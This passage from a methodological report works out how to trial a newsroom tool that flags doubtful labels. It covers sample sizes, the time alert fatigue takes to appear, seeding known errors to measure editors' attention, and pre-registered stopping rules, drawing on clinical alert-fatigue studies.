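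The designers should use logs of which sources users open to measure how often they check. Frequent pop-ups asking "Was this flag useful?" could change what they are meant to measure. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that asking users for feedback lowered their trust.

### How many editors the trial needs

Suppose editors without flags check 40% of the doubtful claims on their own initiative. The designers want to know whether months of false flags have taught the other group to wave marked claims through, so that they check only 30%. If each flag were an independent observation, the number needed in each group would be

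n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

Flags shown to the same editor aren't independent, because careful editors check many and hurried ones check few. If each editor sees 20 flags and the correlation between her decisions is 0.2, the designers have to multiply the number by

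1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8.

That makes about 1,700 flags from 85 editors in each group, or 170 editors altogether. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists ignoring the clustering of flags by editor as a common fault in studies of this kind. With these numbers, ignoring it would make the margin of error look less than half its true size.

Collecting more flags from each editor hardly helps. The number of editors per group is

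353 × (0.2 + 0.8 / flags per editor),

which is 85 with 20 flags each, 72 with 200, and never less than 71. An editor who gets fifty flags a day will supply 20 before lunch, so the trial will run short of editors long before it runs short of flags.

Few newspapers can put 170 people in a trial. Several newsrooms could run it together, or the designers could settle for detecting a larger drop. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% takes only about 19 editors per group, but a trial of that size could easily miss the smaller drop. The designers can also use the silent run to record how often each editor checks doubtful claims before seeing any flags. If those early rates correlate at 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number of editors needed by about half.

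Testing the flags on a small group limits how many users learn to ignore them, but it takes a large group to detect that habit. The designers could start with ten editors and judge only whether the flags are right, which doesn't require a change in the editors' behavior. If the flags are accurate enough, the designers can add the other editors and measure how much attention they pay to the flags.

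### Why a short trial would miss the decline

A decline in responses to alerts can take months. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) covers 178 physicians, whose responses to recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. It puts the fall at 2.7% per time period. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the period as two weeks, while Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as weekly. Two weeks fits better, because 18 falls of 2.7% take 50% down to 31%, and 36 would take it down to 19%.

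At that pace, the response rate after four weeks would be about 47.3%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 5,400 independent flags per group. After 36 weeks, the difference would be large enough to detect with about 95 flags per group. A longer trial therefore needs far fewer editors, though it exposes each of them to more flags.

Even 36 weeks may be too short, since doctors at the Seoul hospital started overriding more alerts only after a year. But Ancker and colleagues found a decline for just one of six new reminders, so the designers shouldn't assume there will be one.

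They also have to decide what counts as a decline. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts. They propose defining it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this definition, but it would suit the newspaper. An editor who stops checking flags on harmless wording but still checks accusations has learned something useful. If she checks both less often, fatigue is a better explanation.

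The measure should include what editors do after they open a flag. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports that, in the recruitment study, referrals of patients to the trial fell faster and further than responses to the alerts. Editors might likewise keep clicking on flags after they have stopped reading the evidence.

### Seeding known errors

Real errors are rare, and the designers don't know where they all are, so they could change a few correct labels to wrong ones and count how many the editors catch. The share of planted errors caught when flagged measures how much attention editors pay to flags. If some planted errors have no flag, the designers can also measure how far editors take a missing flag to mean that a label is correct.

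If editors catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also find 24 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 24 / 0.6 = 40 real errors in all. This assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. With only 20 seeds, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Seeding errors to measure how much attention editors pay to flags can change that attention. Ten seeded errors with flags would raise the share of the original flags that are right from 40 of 230 (17%) to 50 of 240 (21%), which gives editors slightly more reason to check. Seeded errors without flags are riskier because they resemble the confident errors in the betting game, where five were enough to lower bets for the rest of the session. The effect of a single error in that game could have been chance, so a few seeds spread over months may do little harm, but no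 experiment here tested that.

Seeding also involves deception, because an editor who knows which claims are seeded will catch them all. To get editors' consent, the designers can tell them before the trial that some labels will be deliberately wrong, without saying which or when. They can then reveal each wrong label as soon as the editor has made her decision. Even the general warning may make her more careful than usual.

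A seeded error must never reach print, so the publishing software should block the claim until someone restores the correct label. The designers should also leave accusations against real people out of the seeding. If they can't guarantee the block, they should seed errors only in the recruited panel's test articles.

### When to stop

The designers should write the stopping rules before the first editor sees a flag. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a confidence layer will find reasons to give it another month, and editors' attention to the flags may drop the most in that month.

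The designers can set a rule for stopping the trial early based on how often the flags are right. Suppose the silent run suggested that 40% of flags mark a wrong label. The designers could stop the trial if 12 or fewer of the first fifty checked flags are right. This rule would stop a layer that really achieves 40% only about 1% of the time, but would stop one that achieves 17%, like the original flag, about 93% of the time. One editor can check fifty flags in about a working day, so the trial can end before many people have learned to ignore the flags.

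For a later rule about attention, the designers might compare the two groups after 12 and 24 weeks and stop if editors with flags check reliably fewer doubtful claims than editors without them. They need to fix the number of comparisons in advance. If they compare the groups ten times and stop at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, they have about a 19% chance of abandoning a harmless layer. If they plan two comparisons and test each at 2.5%, the chance stays at or below 5%. Someone outside the product team should make the comparisons.

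If the trial stops, the designers should remove the flags and tell the editors what went wrong. They should be careful about promising that the next version will be better. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises restored less trust as failures accumulated, and a broken promise damaged trust more than simpler repairs did. It would be safer to show the editors how many of the new flags were right in the latest silent run, and to try the new version first on colleagues who never saw the old one.
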